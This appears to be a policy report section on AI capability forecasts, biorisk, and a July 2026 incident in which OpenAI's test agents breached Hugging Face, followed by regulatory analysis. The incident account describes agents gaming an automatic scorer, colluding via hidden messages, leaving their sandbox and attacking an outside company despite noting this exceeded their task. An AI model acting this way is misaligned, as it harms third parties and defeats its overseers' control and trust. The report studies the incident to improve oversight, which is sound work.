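AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK government also published that figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate implied.

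Over a year, the two rates give growth of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage tasks of about 16 minutes at this level of reliability. After a year of growth, it could manage tasks of about 45 minutes at the slower rate or about 94 minutes at the faster rate. A hospital that planned on the slower rate would expect task length to grow eightfold in two years, but at the faster rate this would take only about 14 months.

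AISI did not present its curve as a prediction, so calling the eight-month doubling time a failed forecast would be unfair, but anyone who used it to plan defences was treating it as a forecast. The revised estimate does not depend on any single model: leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar rate. AISI doesn't know whether the two newest models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump, and its tests may be too easy to settle this.

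### Abilities without the predicted harm

Models have reached the virology score that experts had linked to a higher risk of an epidemic, but nobody has shown that a model helped cause one. A year or two without such a disaster is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the event is so rare. Researchers can learn much more by asking why no such harm has appeared. There are four likely reasons, and all could be partly true.

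**Safeguards may have worked.** The median expert in FRI's 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also kept their models' weights private and protected them from jailbreaks, and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove almost nine tenths of the risk added by the models. But developers have kept publishing the weights of capable models, and users can remove those models' safeguards. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so some with about o3's general ability were probably available by the end of 2025. Company filters are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

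The best evidence on safeguards would come from following up blocked requests. If investigators found that many of the people who made them had obtained materials or chosen a target, and had given up when the model refused, the safeguards would deserve much of the credit. If such people had switched to open models instead, that would show that the filters were an obstacle, but one attackers could get around.

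**Few people may have tried.** The same investigations would test this by showing whether nearly everyone who asked was curious or joking. Records of misuse can't settle it because they are counts of requests, not of serious attempts. Police would also need to look for people who never used a monitored product, for example by tracing suspicious purchases of laboratory supplies.

**Other steps may have been harder than expected.** This reason has the most direct evidence, which comes from the laboratory trial of novices. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish the core tasks, both with and without models. They expected 12% of those without models to finish, but only 6.6% did. The virologists among them made the worst predictions, with medians of 30% for novices without models and 40% for those with them. Superforecasters were closer, at 8% and 16%. Virologists may forget how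 hard the work is for a beginner, although FRI warns that the groups of forecasters were too small to firmly conclude which predicted better.

A trial with current models could show whether the same steps still stop people, especially if the organisers recorded where each participant got stuck. Court cases might also help, because prosecutors sometimes reconstruct what a would-be attacker managed to do and where he failed.

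**Harm may have gone undetected.** An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be hard to miss, but its cause might not be clear. Smaller harms, particularly fraud and data theft, can escape notice. Even when a victim finds an intrusion, it may not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Investigators could estimate how common such cases are by taking a random sample of intrusions and comparing the victims' records with those of AI companies.

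For biology, the best-supported explanation is that the practical work is difficult, but better models or laboratory tools could overturn this explanation more easily than any other. Learning that few people had tried would offer only limited reassurance, because a single determined group could change that.

### A break-in during a test

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies and researchers, began in July 2026 with an ordinary test of hacking ability. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, running them as thousands of agents, each with its own task. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure everything the models could do. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

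Each of the 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and at least some were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

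The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for ways to fool it. They went onto the internet to do this, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They obtained limited private data and copied some of the company's private code. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the strings were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the effort.

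Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company probably went beyond their task, but continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to training that had rewarded earlier models for cheating in complicated ways.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following dates:

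- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a similar message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a run of the same test but advised that there was no need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the software system offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise that agents had been working together.
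- On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network. It made the connection the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these signs. That seems fair, though their importance was less obvious at the time.

METR's account is only partly independent. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, but they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions,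 but it stands by its conclusions.

Even people who study this kind of danger did not expect the attack, and one of the investigators later wrote a personal essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). The forecasts discussed above covered test scores, laboratory skills and human-caused epidemics, but not the likelihood that a company's own agents would attack an outsider during a test.

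### Why rules for deployed models miss internal use

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. If so, a regulator could have correctly judged GPT-5.6 Sol safe enough for customers and still failed to prevent the attack. The danger came from a version without those safeguards and from a model that no customer would ever use.

A deployment standard usually applies when a company is about to release a model, but by then the company may have been running it for months. Such standards also tend to assume a malicious user, so they cover how well the model refuses requests and who has access. In the July incident, the users were OpenAI's own researchers, who had given the agents an authorised task. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,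 compares the incident to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers.

OpenAI's policy had much the same gap, because its Preparedness Framework required full safeguards during development only for Critical models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

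American state laws mention internal use but require little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those descriptions. Developers also send California regular summaries of these risks, which the public does not see. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face attack would not count as a reportable incident under those two laws or Illinois's law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would cover internal use, but Congress has not passed the act.

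*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident under the Act but that developers may not have to report future ones.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used more general law to sue OpenAI over how it tests and develops models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants the court to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the suit also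 alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. But lawmakers can't just apply the release standard earlier, because developers have to run dangerous models without safeguards to find out how dangerous they are, and a rule that barred all such use would prevent those tests. A better rule for internal use would be based on how well the company contains the model, whether someone is monitoring it and how quickly they can stop it.

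Developers can monitor a test without changing its result. A filter that blocks hacking would lower the model's score, but a monitor that only watches for activity outside the permitted targets would not affect it unless someone had good reason to stop the run. OpenAI's agents worked for days without such a monitor. The company now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

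### When a verdict expires

The incident also exposed a limit of testing agents one at a time. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A developer might correctly find that a single agent can't carry out an attack, but that finding would no longer apply if the developer then let customers run hundreds of agents together, even if the model hadn't changed.

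The formula for attacks used earlier, N × a × u, shows how a model's risk can change while its weights stay the same. In an invented case, 20 people a year try to use a model for an attack, 2% of them get useful help, and that help raises each one's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The added risk of a successful attack is 0.08% a year. A year later, a jailbreak has spread, so 6% get useful help, and new laboratory services have doubled the help's effect on the chance of success. The added risk is now 0.48% a year, six times as high and above the 0.4% at which the $20 million safeguard in the earlier example became worth buying.

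NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of AI in biology, describes agents that combine a language model with specialised biological tools. It also reports that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. A developer that cleared a model because novices lacked laboratory skill would have to reassess it if novices could pay a cloud laboratory to do the work.

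The risk from an existing model also changes as defences change. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders now have a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage" in cybersecurity. OpenAI sells tools to those defenders, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound. If organisations use the time to fix their software, an existing model becomes less dangerous. If they don't, attackers may catch up as they learn to use the model. Restrictions, like clearances, can therefore become outdated. In the invented case, compulsory screening of DNA orders might halve the value of the model's help and bring the risk back to 0.24%.

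A developer can't repeat every test each time something changes. It could instead list the assumptions behind its verdict when it makes the decision, and test again when one of them fails. These changes would justify a new test:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model gains internet access, laboratory equipment or a way to work with other agents | Tests without that access | The same tasks with the new access |
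| Running the model becomes much cheaper | Failures under a tight computing limit | The failed tasks with a larger limit |
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals the weights | The estimate of how many people get help | What people can do with the safeguards removed |
| A new tool or service removes a difficult step | A rule-out based on that step | Whether the remaining steps still stop people |
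| Monitoring reveals behaviour that the tests missed | The tests themselves | That behaviour, in longer and more realistic tasks |
| Defenders fix the relevant weaknesses | The need for a restriction | Whether the model still helps attackers |

A new version of the model needs its own check even if its name stays the same, because it may be more capable, as the later version of Mythos Preview was. Developers should also set a date for a fresh review, because nobody will notice every change in how people use a model. The interval should depend on how fast the surrounding tools and defences are changing. AISI's doubling times are a poor guide to that interval because they measure progress from one model to the next.

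A new test of an open-weight model can't lead to a recall, but it can warn defenders and inform the decision about the next release. If a model is still inside a company, a new test can lead the company to stop the work altogether. OpenAI's whole test depended on the assumption that the sandboxes kept the agents isolated, which the alarm on 27 June contradicted. If OpenAI had treated the alarm as a reason to stop and check, it would have stopped two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
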